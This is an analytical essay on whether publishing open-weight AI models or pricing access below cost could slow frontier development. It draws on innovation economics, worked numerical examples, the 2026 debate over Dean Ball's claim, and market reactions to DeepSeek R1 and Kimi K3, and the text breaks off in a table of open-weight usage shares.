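# Whether giving AI models away or selling them cheaply can slow the development of dangerous AI

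## The proposal and what it would have to achieve

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and some people fear that such models will become dangerous because they are too hard to control or too useful to someone planning an attack. A developer that shared this fear could try to slow the work down by publishing its models for anyone to use for free, or by selling access to them for less than it costs to run them. Rivals would then struggle to charge much for a better model, and so would have less reason to train one. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, made the same causal claim, but as a criticism, when he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist".

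Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing down" to cover three things: slower progress across the field, as would happen if funding fell; a shift of effort away from riskier work; and a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The giveaway strategy aims to slow the whole field by reducing developers' profits, and therefore their funding. This affects careful developers as well as careless ones.

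### How a developer pays for its next model

The money comes from customers, investors or, for some developers, a parent company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus (the "S-1") that a company must publish before selling shares on the American stock market. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. The loss is a poor guide to what the company spends because, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026), it came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that their holders can convert into Anthropic shares.

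Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the half-year. He put its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, of which the cash on hand would cover about a sixth. The rest has to come from future customers and investors, and investors will supply it only if they expect customers to pay well over cost. The strategy aims to weaken that expectation. Investors can change their minds quickly. Khaleej Times reported that some of them valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before, after the company disclosed some financial details. However, with $131 billion on hand, Anthropic can go on training models for some time after its margins shrink.

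A developer that is part of a larger company is less exposed to a fall in the price of model access. Meta and Google can pay for training out of advertising revenue, which such a fall does not directly reduce.

### What publishing weights means

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the file private and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). It can raise the price, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Any company with suitable chips can then offer the model to customers, and competition between these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing.

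Publication is irreversible. The developer can delete its own copy and decline to publish a successor, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or enforce its rules on them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay, points out that a developer may train a model not to hack, but anybody who downloads the weights can train it to hack again.

This permanence is partly an advantage for the strategy. Rivals can wait for a price cut to end, since the developer that made it may run short of money, but a published model stays available. It does become outdated, however. The same essay puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and says the gap has held for several years. A single release therefore puts downward pressure on the price of models at or below its own level, but this effect weakens each month as the frontier (the highest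 capability of any existing model) advances. A developer that wants to maintain the effect has to keep publishing new models.

### Forms of the proposal

Publishing a model's weights is the most drastic form of the proposal. Additional users cost the publisher nothing, because they supply their own computing power.

With below-cost pricing, the developer keeps the weights and sells access for less than it costs to serve, or gives access away, and covers the loss from other income or from its investors. It can stop at any time, but the loss grows with every new customer.

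In another version, a leading developer holds a finished improvement in reserve and signals that it will release the improvement, or cut prices, if anyone spends enough to catch up. This version doesn't require the developer to give anything away up front.

The last form of the proposal would make it easier for customers to change suppliers, without changing the models themselves. *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a short forum post, argues that OpenAI repeatedly needs money from investors, who provide it only if they expect OpenAI to charge more than the cost of computing. OpenAI could do so if its models were uniquely good, or if customers who had written their software around its interface didn't want to rewrite it. Free software libraries that let a programmer swap one company's model for another's would remove that second source of profit, leaving suppliers to compete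 on price. The post suggests publicising and improving an existing library, litellm. It concedes that easier switching might speed up the commercial adoption of AI, but guesses that the effect would be small.

A more serious difficulty is that customers may already have little reluctance to switch between AI developers. *unit economics vs the singularity*, a 2026 post, argues that AI developers do not benefit from high switching costs as ordinary software companies do. If so, the strategy has already had much of its effect without anyone pursuing it, yet developers are still training new models. According to the post, this is because a developer that cannot offer the cheapest model has to keep offering the best one.

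### Where the idea comes from

The economic mechanism is older than its application to AI. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models an economy with two kinds of inventor. Companies invent for profit and sell each new product at a monopoly price, while philanthropists' inventions sell at the cost of production. Each philanthropic invention adds to the stock of inventions, so growth rises immediately. But consumers shift some of their spending to the philanthropists' products, which lowers the companies' profits, and the companies invent less. In the long run, total innovation can be lower than it would have been without the philanthropists. In Saint-Paul's calculations, a small amount of philanthropic invention always lowered long-run growth if the companies' markup over cost was below 70 per cent.

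The speed-up comes before the slow-down, which is a problem if dangerous AI is only a few years away. The model also deals with the number of different products in an economy, whereas AI developers release better and better versions of the same product.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017) was the earliest careful treatment of this question for AI. By openness, Bostrom mainly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He argued that a general rule pushing every developer towards openness would cut the monopoly profits that reward invention, but would also spare researchers from duplicating one another's work. He thought there was no general answer about which effect would be larger. His best guess was that progress would speed up if a single developer chose to be open, although he cited Saint-Paul's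 model as a case in which even one innovator giving its work away reduces total spending on research.

Bostrom limited this guess to theoretical work and better methods, as opposed to a particular product that competes directly with commercial ones. An open-weight model that does the same job as a paid model is such a product. Bostrom therefore leans against the proposal in general but leaves open the one case it depends on.

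He did not expect modest changes in openness to affect the speed of AI development much. He worried more that openness would narrow the gaps between developers. If a powerful system needed six months of safety work after it was otherwise ready, a developer with close rivals could not do that work without losing its lead.

The idea later came up in online forums about AI risk, where a participant asked in 2020 what would happen if AI became a commodity. The questioner noted the usual view that fierce competition would make companies cut corners on safety, whereas a monopolist would be freer to take care, but added that commoditization might also reduce research. One reply was that the large technology companies were already giving away code, data and trained models without harm to themselves, because they earned their money from phones and advertising, and someone with a better image classifier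 was no threat to Google. This is a good objection, and it implies that the developers the strategy can hurt are those that make their living by selling the model itself. Few large developers did so in 2020, but OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

Others proposed different ways to reduce the profit from AI. Under a 2023 forum proposal, governments would tax AI profits, at 80 per cent or more in the most ambitious version, or make advanced models hard to use commercially. A tax would remove the reward without handing anyone a model, though its proposer admitted that one country's tax would not stop a race elsewhere. Grace had suggested that AI companies could slow one another down by publishing *less* useful research, which is close to the opposite of giving models away.

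In 2024, *Anthropic AI made the right call* applied the argument to a real case, defending Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus, a closed model that some people had criticised for pushing the frontier forward. The post argued that when several comparable companies compete, investors cannot tell which will win, so they split their money, and they also expect the companies to have less pricing power later. Total investment falls only if lower expected profits lead investors to put in less, since splitting the same sum between companies does not reduce it. The post offers no evidence that this happens.

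The post also dismissed the worry that more competitors would make an agreement to stop less likely, arguing that no agreement was coming anyway. That argument was easier to make in 2024 than it is now. By October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown in developing advanced models, and Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The number of companies that would have to agree therefore now matters in practice.

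A formal model, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, followed in May 2024. The same year, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, said it was uncertain how open weights affect concentration in the AI industry.

### Earning less, investing less, arriving later

Much of the disagreement about the strategy comes from treating three possible results as one: a rival earns less, a rival invests less in training, and dangerous capabilities arrive later. Only the third is the strategy's goal, and giving a model away can reduce a rival's earnings without delaying dangerous capabilities.

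Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on a new model and expects the model to bring in $30 billion. A competitor then publishes a free model that is nearly as good, and the expected income drops to $15 billion. The company still trains its model on the same date, because the expected income is still more than the $10 billion cost.

Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described a powerful coding model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that cost its users pennies in the summer of 2026, when technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing. Falling prices and heavy investment can therefore occur together, but their coexistence doesn't show how much companies would have invested if prices had held up.

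Lower investment might not cause a delay either. A company short of money can cut other spending before it cuts research, and it has reason to if it thinks its survival depends on research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Even if one company does fall behind, another company or a government may reach the dangerous capability on the original date, in which case there is no delay.

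A fall in a developer's share price after a free release is evidence about expected earnings, while spending plans and funding rounds are evidence about investment. None of this evidence can show that a capability arrived later than it otherwise would have.

### The steps that must hold

For the strategy to do what its supporters want, all of the following have to be true.

1. A free or cheap model lowers the return on training a better one, that is, the extra income a developer expects from the new model, set against the cost of making it.
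2. Leading developers and their investors respond by spending less. They might instead spend more, to get clear of the free competition.
3. The developer that gives its models away can afford to continue, and the companies it drives out are ones that would otherwise have moved the frontier.
4. A release costs rivals more in lost income than it gives them in knowledge and usable capability.
5. Developers that do not depend on profit, governments above all, do not make up the difference.
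6. The delay leaves people safer, even after allowing for misuse of the released weights and for closer competition among the developers that remain.

The proposal works only if all six steps hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, the proposal would have about a 12 per cent chance of working. The chances are surely not independent, and some failures would be worse than others. If customers ignore the free model, its developer has wasted some money. But if rivals gain more by learning from the release than they lose in revenue, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, and nobody can take the weights back.

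## What a free model does to the return on training a better one

A customer who can use a good model for free will pay no more for a better one than the improvement is worth to them. The formal analysis of May 2024 shows that this reduces the return on training the next model only under certain conditions.

### What an upgrade earns

The analysis imagines one company selling a closed model to *n* identical customers. A model that cost *x* dollars to train is worth f(*x*) dollars a day to each customer, and f rises with *x* because a more expensive training run produces a better model. The best open-weight model cost *x*, and the company's own model cost *y*, which is more. Since customers can have f(*x*) for free, the most they will pay is the difference between the two models. Over *m* days the company takes in

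*n* × *m* × (f(*y*) − f(*x*)).

A better free model raises f(*x*) and lowers this sum. Now suppose the company is considering a still better model of cost *z*. With the new model it would take in *n* × *m* × (f(*z*) − f(*x*)). Subtracting what it would earn by keeping the old one leaves the gain from upgrading:

*n* × *m* × (f(*z*) − f(*y*)).

The term f(*x*) has cancelled. As long as the free model is worse than the one the company already sells, it reduces the company's income by the same amount whether or not the company upgrades, so it doesn't affect whether upgrading is profitable.

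Suppose a free model is worth $60 a day to a customer, a company's current model $80 and its next model $100. The company has 1 million customers every day of the year and charges them the difference in value between its model and the free one. The current model then brings in $7.3 billion a year and the next would bring in $14.6 billion, so upgrading adds $7.3 billion. If somebody publishes a free model worth $75, those incomes fall to $1.8 billion and $9.1 billion. The company loses three-quarters of its present income, but upgrading still adds $7.3 billion.

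The return on training a better model falls once the free model is better than the one on sale. If the free model is worth $90, nobody pays for the $80 model. The next model, worth $10 more than the free one, would bring in $3.65 billion, all of it gain because the company would otherwise earn nothing. A $5 billion training run that would have been profitable before now loses money. In this analysis, a free model discourages training only if the company expects it to overtake the model the company sells today.

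The company has to decide based on what it expects, because it commits the money months before it has anything to sell. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the free model will reach $90, the expected gain is about $5.5 billion and the $5 billion run still goes ahead. The company cancels only if it thinks the chance exceeds 63 per cent. A credible announcement of a free model could therefore have much of the same effect as releasing one.

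The return also depends on when the free model improves. Suppose it stays at $60 for the first part of the year and then jumps to $90. The upgrade gains $20 per customer per day before the jump and $10 after it, so a $5 billion run breaks even if the jump comes on day 135, about four and a half months into the year. Estimates of how far open models trail fall on both sides of that. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nathan Lambert, a former developer of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at no less than four months and guessed six. In my example, a month or two either way can decide whether a run pays, though the figures can't settle anything about real companies.

 

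In June 2026 Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), described the same short window from a developer's side. Ball wrote that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink, so every week of delay hurts. In the example, each week at the front accounts for $140 million of the gain from upgrading.

In this algebra, a free model can turn the whole project into a loss, but it doesn't give a company that goes ahead anyway a reason to choose a smaller training run. Suppose the company could spend $8 billion on a $110 model instead of $5 billion on the $100 one. The extra $10 a day brings in $3.65 billion for an extra $3 billion of training, and the free model doesn't change either figure as long as both new models are better than it.

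The 2024 analysis leaves out the cost of running a model, on the ground that it is small compared with revenue. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* objects that running any model costs money, open or closed, and that the cost grows with use. The omission matters only when one model is much cheaper to run than the other. If both cost $5 a day to run, customers pay that either way, and the difference between the models stays the same. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported average costs per task of $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who switched from Sol to the open model would have saved ten cents a task, which puts little pressure on OpenAI's price.

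A bigger simplification is that the company has no closed rivals. If a competitor sells a closed model worth $85 at cost price, the company can charge only $15 for its $100 model. Whether the free model is worth $60 or $80 then makes no difference, because it matters only when it is the best alternative. The analysis bases this simplification on the assumption that models specialise, so that each developer has something like a monopoly in an area such as programming or writing.

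### When a free model makes the upgrade worth more

The example so far assumes that customers will pay for any improvement. Suppose instead that they stay with the free model unless the paid one is worth at least $15 a day more to them. They might prefer to run a model on their own machines, or they might not think a small improvement is worth the trouble of a contract. The rest of the example stays the same.

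With the free model at $60, the current model clears the bar by $5 and the upgrade gains $7.3 billion, as before, so an $8 billion training run doesn't pay. If the free model improves to $75, the current model is only $5 better and loses all its customers. The next model would be $25 better and would bring in $9.1 billion. All of that is gain because the current model no longer earns anything, so the $8 billion run now pays. If the free model improves further, to $90, the next model can't clear the bar either and the upgrade gains nothing.

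| Daily value of the free model | Income from current model, $15 bar | Income from next model, $15 bar | Gain from upgrading, $15 bar | Gain from upgrading, no bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $7.30bn | $14.60bn | $7.30bn | $7.30bn |
| $70 | $0 | $10.95bn | $10.95bn | $7.30bn |
| $75 | $0 | $9.13bn | $9.13bn | $7.30bn |
| $85 | $0 | $5.48bn | $5.48bn | $5.48bn |
| $90 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3.65bn |

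This is the escape effect, in which competition takes away what a firm earns from its existing product and so raises the gain from building a better one. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described the effect in July 2026, without using the term, when it wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI must "sprint" to stay ahead of developers that give their models away. In the example, the $8 billion run is profitable only while the free model is worth between $65 and about $78. Someone using the giveaway strategy would have to avoid that range without knowing how much customers value the free model or what the company has in training.

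The company is still much worse off. It used to earn $7.3 billion without training anything, and now it spends $8 billion to earn $9.1 billion. A release can therefore hurt a developer badly and also cause a training run that would not otherwise have happened.

A commenter on the 2024 analysis imagined a similar case, in which a developer wants to make money but would prefer not to push the frontier forward as fast as it can. With no free competition, this developer can survive on revenue from its existing models. When free models come close to its own, it has to build better ones, and when they catch up, it goes bankrupt. The original example produces all three outcomes, even without the $15 bar, if the developer needs $5 billion a year to survive. With the free model at $60, the developer earns $7.3 billion and doesn't need a better model. At $75, its current model brings in only $1.8 billion,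 so it needs the next one. At $90, even the next one brings in too little for it to survive.

The analyst replied that a developer whose reluctance grew in proportion to its lead over the free model would behave like one with a proportionally smaller income, so the conclusion would not change. The two agreed that the argument needs a threshold somewhere. It could be a minimum income or a minimum improvement that customers will pay for.

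Another objection, from one commenter, was that founders who get a company off the ground tend to believe strongly in their own chances, so it takes them a long time to slow down after learning that money will be hard to make, and competition spurs them on in the meantime. This seems right about founders, but a founder who needs several billion dollars has to persuade investors, who may be less confident. The objection is therefore weaker for developers that depend on outside money than for those with a rich parent company or large cash reserves.

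Another commenter pointed out that a company that knows a free model as good as its own is coming will want to release its next model before its customers leave. In the example without the bar, the upgrade gains $20 million a day before the free model jumps to $90 and $10 million a day afterwards, so the company has a good reason to finish early. The same announcement can therefore lead one company to cancel a training run and another, which is further along, to hurry.

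Which version of the example is closer to the truth depends on how customers behave. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3 appeared. Mowshowitz said that for a large share of his own use he would pay ten times as much for the best closed models as for those one step down. Both can be true, since customers differ, but losing customers with simple needs doesn't necessarily lower the return on training a better model. Suppose 600,000 of the million customers get no benefit from anything better than a $75 model. When a free model reaches that level, the company loses the $3.3 billion a year they used to pay, which matters if it needs the cash for training. But it loses none of the gain from upgrading, because those customers were never going to pay more for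 a $100 model.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists argued about how competition affects innovation for decades before anyone applied the question to AI. Joseph Schumpeter thought that competition discourages innovation by removing the profits that reward it. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist can have less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already had. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews this debate and the attempts to test these theories.

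*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to combine the two ideas. In its theory, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. If the leader's profit is set at 1 and the laggard's at 0, level firms each earn between 0 and ½, depending on how hard they compete. A level firm that gets ahead gains ½ if the two were colluding fully and each earning ½, but gains 1 if they were competing so hard that neither earned anything. Competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate. It gives a laggard less reason, because drawing level brings it ½ under full collusion and no immediate profit under the fiercest competition.

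By their formulas, if a laggard can't copy the leader for free, going from full collusion to the fiercest competition raises the rate of innovation of a firm level with its rival by about 41 per cent and lowers a laggard's by about 20 per cent. The effect on the whole economy depends on how many industries have level firms. Weak competition gives level firms little reason to innovate, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up innovation. Once competition is fierce, level firms soon pull ahead of their rivals and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries are uneven and more competition slows innovation. Innovation across the economy therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, unless copying is very hard or very easy. The theory predicts that competition only reduces innovation if copying is very hard, and only increases it if copying is very easy. A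 published AI model increases competition by lowering prices, and it also makes copying easier.

Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each company's American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, on a scale where 1 means that firms make no profit beyond the cost of their capital. Across 354 combinations of industry and year, patenting rose with competition until the measure reached about 0.95, then fell. That level is equivalent to a 5 per cent margin and was close to the median. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms had similar levels of technology.

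Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The study therefore used changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, which affected different industries at different times for reasons that had little to do with patents. The curve kept its shape. Research spending is closer than patents to what the giveaway strategy tries to reduce. Using it instead gave a curve of the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

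Later findings vary. Griffith and Van Reenen cite support for the upside-down U from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa, but also a study of American data that found a negative relationship between competition and innovation, and a Spanish one that found a positive relationship. Correa attributed the 2005 curve to a statistical error, and found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards. Griffith and Van Reenen think the upside-down U "has held up reasonably well", and that on average competition encourages innovation more than it discourages it. Their assessment is not independent, since Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study.

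Trying to place AI on the curve would be a mistake. The study covered industries such as steel, textiles and razor blades, and its measure of competition would be misleading for AI companies. A developer that spends most of its income on research can report little profit, and so appear to face fierce competition, even if it charges customers far more than its models cost to run. The theory also leaves out the situation that matters most here, in which leading developers keep training new models with free ones close behind. In the theory, a leader never innovates, because the laggard automatically copies its previous step.

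The reasoning about who responds in which way carries over better. A leading developer earns a lot from its current model and can lose those earnings to a free one, so it may have to train a better model. A weaker developer whose paid model is already worse than the free one has no such earnings to lose, and a better free model only raises the level it must reach. Suppose such a company could train an $80 model for a million customers of its own. This would bring in $7.3 billion if the free model were a $60 one, but only $1.8 billion if it were a $75 one. The release is therefore most likely to discourage companies that were not advancing the frontier anyway, which is a problem for a strategy that aims to slow the frontier.

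### The dispute over Ball's claim

On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 was announced, Ball wrote in a post that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (capital spending). *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that when others challenged him, he distinguished between the spread of AI and its development. On this view, open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do, but they slow the advance of the frontier because nobody will spend billions on a model that a free one will soon match. The Decoder noted that Ball's employer sells closed models and faces price pressure from open ones.

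This is the 2024 analysis applied to a free model that overtakes the paid one. It likewise depends on free models arriving before a developer has earned back its training costs, and on developers expecting them to keep arriving. Ball's account of Kimi K3 doesn't establish that these conditions hold. He judged it about equal to the best public models of early 2026, and doubted that it was cheap to run. A free model that is several months behind and costs nearly as much to use may still have no effect on the gain from upgrading. Ball's case therefore rests on the models he expects to follow Kimi K3.

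He also treats training and capital spending as the same thing, but data centres run open models too. The Decoder suggested that more efficient models might increase AI use so much that demand for computing would grow. Developers might then train fewer frontier models while cloud companies built more data centres. Mowshowitz takes Ball's claim to be about the capabilities of the largest frontier models rather than the use of chips, and that version is easier to defend.

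Lambert, who favours open models, thought Ball was right about the economics. He argued in Interconnects that strong open models cut closed developers' margins, leaving them less profit to put into future models. Investors also provide less money because they expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. He expected this to delay the most transformative AI, though not by enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomed the delay because it would give people more time to deal with new capabilities while businesses adapted cheap models to their own uses.

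The 2024 analysis leaves out the point about reinvested profit, because it assumes a company can train whenever training is profitable. The point holds only if developers can't easily replace lost profit with outside money. If they could, a company with a worthwhile project would borrow, as Griffith and Van Reenen point out about innovation in general. They also cite a study by Kang of every cartel that American authorities prosecuted, which found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after they were suppressed. Kang attributed the difference to the cartels' easier finances. This gives Lambert some support, although cartel members are not typical firms. Lambert's argument also requires the shortage of money to outweigh the escape effect. The escape effect could come first and the shortage later. In the earlier example, the company trained its $8 billion model because of competition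 from a free one, and ended the year with far less money for its next model.

Kristian Stout (2026) rejected Ball's view in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the law and economics site Truth on the Market. He argued that investment can continue after a product becomes a cheap commodity. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it, and made their money from data, distribution and applications. Stout also thought Ball's position inconsistent. If customers still pay for frontier models, free models are little threat to the frontier, and if they don't, customers have decided that frontier models aren't worth the price.

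I don't think the charge of inconsistency succeeds.

A model can be worth far more to its users than it earns its developer. In the first example, the new model is worth $100 a day to each customer, but the developer can charge only $10 a day because a free model already provides $90 of that value. The $5 billion training run therefore loses money, even though the model is valuable. A developer can also lose money if customers pay willingly for a frontier model, but for too few months to cover the cost of training it.

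The comparison with Linux is better. It applies to companies that can earn more from another product when models improve, and it assumes that those companies also pay for the training. Mowshowitz considered a similar comparison with Google's support for Android and doubted that the approach would make financial sense at current levels of AI investment. A company might spend a modest amount on free software to sell more of something else. Training runs that cost billions require a much larger return from the other product, and a company could often get that return by using a rival's free model instead of training its own.

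A shorter reply, *Open-source communism*, compared model weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft develop without selling. It predicted that as models become more alike, customers will care less about raw intelligence and more about the tools and services around it. That shift may well keep American developers in business, which addresses the fear that OpenAI will fail. But customers who care less about raw intelligence will also pay less for a more intelligent model, which lowers the return on training one. The prediction therefore gives some support to the claim that open models slow frontier development.

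Chizhik reported a different kind of objection from Neil Chilson, a former US Federal Trade Commission official. Chilson argued that applying AI to real problems is also acceleration, so Ball's claim is true only if acceleration means just the development of new models. That narrower meaning is the right one for the giveaway strategy, provided that the danger comes from more capable models and not from wider use of existing ones.

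According to Mowshowitz, open models help other developers catch up, which he thought had mattered historically, but they also reduce the reward for innovation. He expected the second effect to be larger if every developer had to publish its frontier models. In the terms of the 2024 analysis, such a rule would make the free model as good as the new one from the first day, so the developer would earn nothing from having trained it. A single release from a developer several months behind is a much weaker measure.

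Ball's argument has a further difficulty if free models depend on closed ones. Mowshowitz believes that Chinese developers deliberately follow American ones, copying techniques and training partly on their models' outputs. If competition from free models stopped the leaders from training, the followers would have less to copy, and free models would improve more slowly. In the example, if the free model stalled at $75, the upgrade from $80 to $100 would be worth the full $7.3 billion, and the leader would have reason to start training again. If so, free models could lengthen the time between frontier models, but they would not end frontier training unless their developers could keep improving them on their own.

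## How leading developers responded to strong free models, 2025–2026

The open-weight releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed investors, and so provide a rough test of the theory that free models discourage frontier training. If the theory is right, the leading developers should have had more trouble raising money after these releases, or spent less on new models. Share prices fell both times, but the developers kept raising money and releasing models, and the cloud companies that supply their computing planned to spend more than before.

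### DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which worked in a similar way. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one trading session, according to IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. Investors feared that AI would need much less computing than they had assumed. The giveaway strategy relies on a different fear, that customers will stop paying for better models. A developer that learns to train with fewer chips might keep its prices the same and use the savings to train a larger model.

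*Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026) recalled that American shares quickly recovered from the fall and technology companies went on building data centres. Investors also kept backing the developers. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion later that year, when it raised $13 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion in June 2025.

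In early 2025 an Axios columnist warned that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture capital funds that had bet everything on frontier developers. By summer 2026 the same columnist admitted, in *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (Axios, 2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had since released much more powerful models and greatly increased their revenue. They received over 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026.

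Growing demand may explain why R1 did so little to deter developers. In the earlier example, a free model worth $90 a day made a $5 billion training run unprofitable for a developer with a million customers. With three million customers, the run would bring in $10.95 billion, more than covering its cost. If the market is growing fast enough, a free model can therefore take away most of what each customer would have paid and still fail to discourage training. The market was growing very fast. In October 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic target was annualised revenue of $26 billion by the end of 2026. It took in nearly two-thirds of that sum in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

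Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also rose, from $410 billion in 2025 to about $725 billion planned for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The companies made those plans before K3. This evidence doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody can observe what investors would have done without R1.

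### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. The next day Taiwan's main share index fell by more than 6 per cent and Japanese markets by 4 per cent, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index in the US was down 2 per cent soon after it opened. Shares in TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, fell 7 per cent although the company had just reported a 77 per cent rise in operating profit. A major index of chip companies lost 10 per cent over the week, according to Mint's *What to know about the Chinese AI models rattling US stocks*. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, but Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, estimated that K3 had taken about $314 billion off their combined value.

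There was other bad news the week K3 came out. The chipmaker Micron had already lost much of its value since a record high in late June, and oil prices were rising after American attacks in Iran. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4 per cent that Thursday after reports that it was delaying a flagship model. Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won't crimp demand for picks and shovels* attributed a 10 per cent fall in Alphabet's shares in the days after K3's debut to worry about open-weight models. The delay or the company's accounts may have caused some of that fall. Willhöft (2026), in *Kimi K3 greift an*, noted that Alphabet had just reported its first negative free cash flow in 20 years, meaning that it had invested more cash than its business brought in.

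The cloud companies did not cut their investment plans in response. In July Alphabet raised its capital spending plan for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune. Live Trading News' *AI Development* (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs note of 7 August in which analysts' forecasts for the large American cloud companies totaled nearly $800 billion. That is more than the $725 billion planned in the spring, although the two totals may cover slightly different companies. These figures are evidence against the broad version of Ball's claim, about capital spending, but weaker evidence about frontier training.

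Anthropic and OpenAI both lowered their prices. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Opus 5. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) About an hour later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at roughly half the price of the versions they replaced. The Financial Times saw the two launches as a sign of an intensifying price war with Chinese rivals, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026).

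However, OpenAI was considering deep price cuts before K3 existed. In June, Agenda Digitale's *AI, scoppia la guerra dei prezzi grazie alla Cina* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the aim was to avoid losing customers to Anthropic. Competition between two closed developers can lower prices without a free model. Low prices also do not always last. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first list-price increase for an open model according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

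Prices for the most expensive models rose, however. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models at Vercel, a company whose gateway lets programmers send requests to many developers' models through one connection. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, which reported this, also found a limit to what customers would pay. The share of gateway spending that went to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, dropped from 13.2 per cent in July to 4.9 per cent in August. Teams that cut back moved most often to Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token. Opus 5, also an Anthropic model, was therefore a stronger competitor to Fable 5 than K3 was, even though K3 was available for free.

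The developers also did not space out their releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out, and three weeks later Anthropic and Astra's developer launched new models within an hour of each other. More than half of the language-model requests on Vercel's gateway later went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. In the month after a model's use peaked, three-quarters of the teams using it moved to another. These figures are equally consistent with the escape effect and with Ball's description of a short period in which to earn back the cost of training.

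### What customers use and what they pay for

Open-weight models went from a small fraction of the tokens on Vercel's gateway to most of them in under a year. The June and July figures below come from two Vercel reports, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie, and the December and September figures come from Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter.

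| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | no figure |
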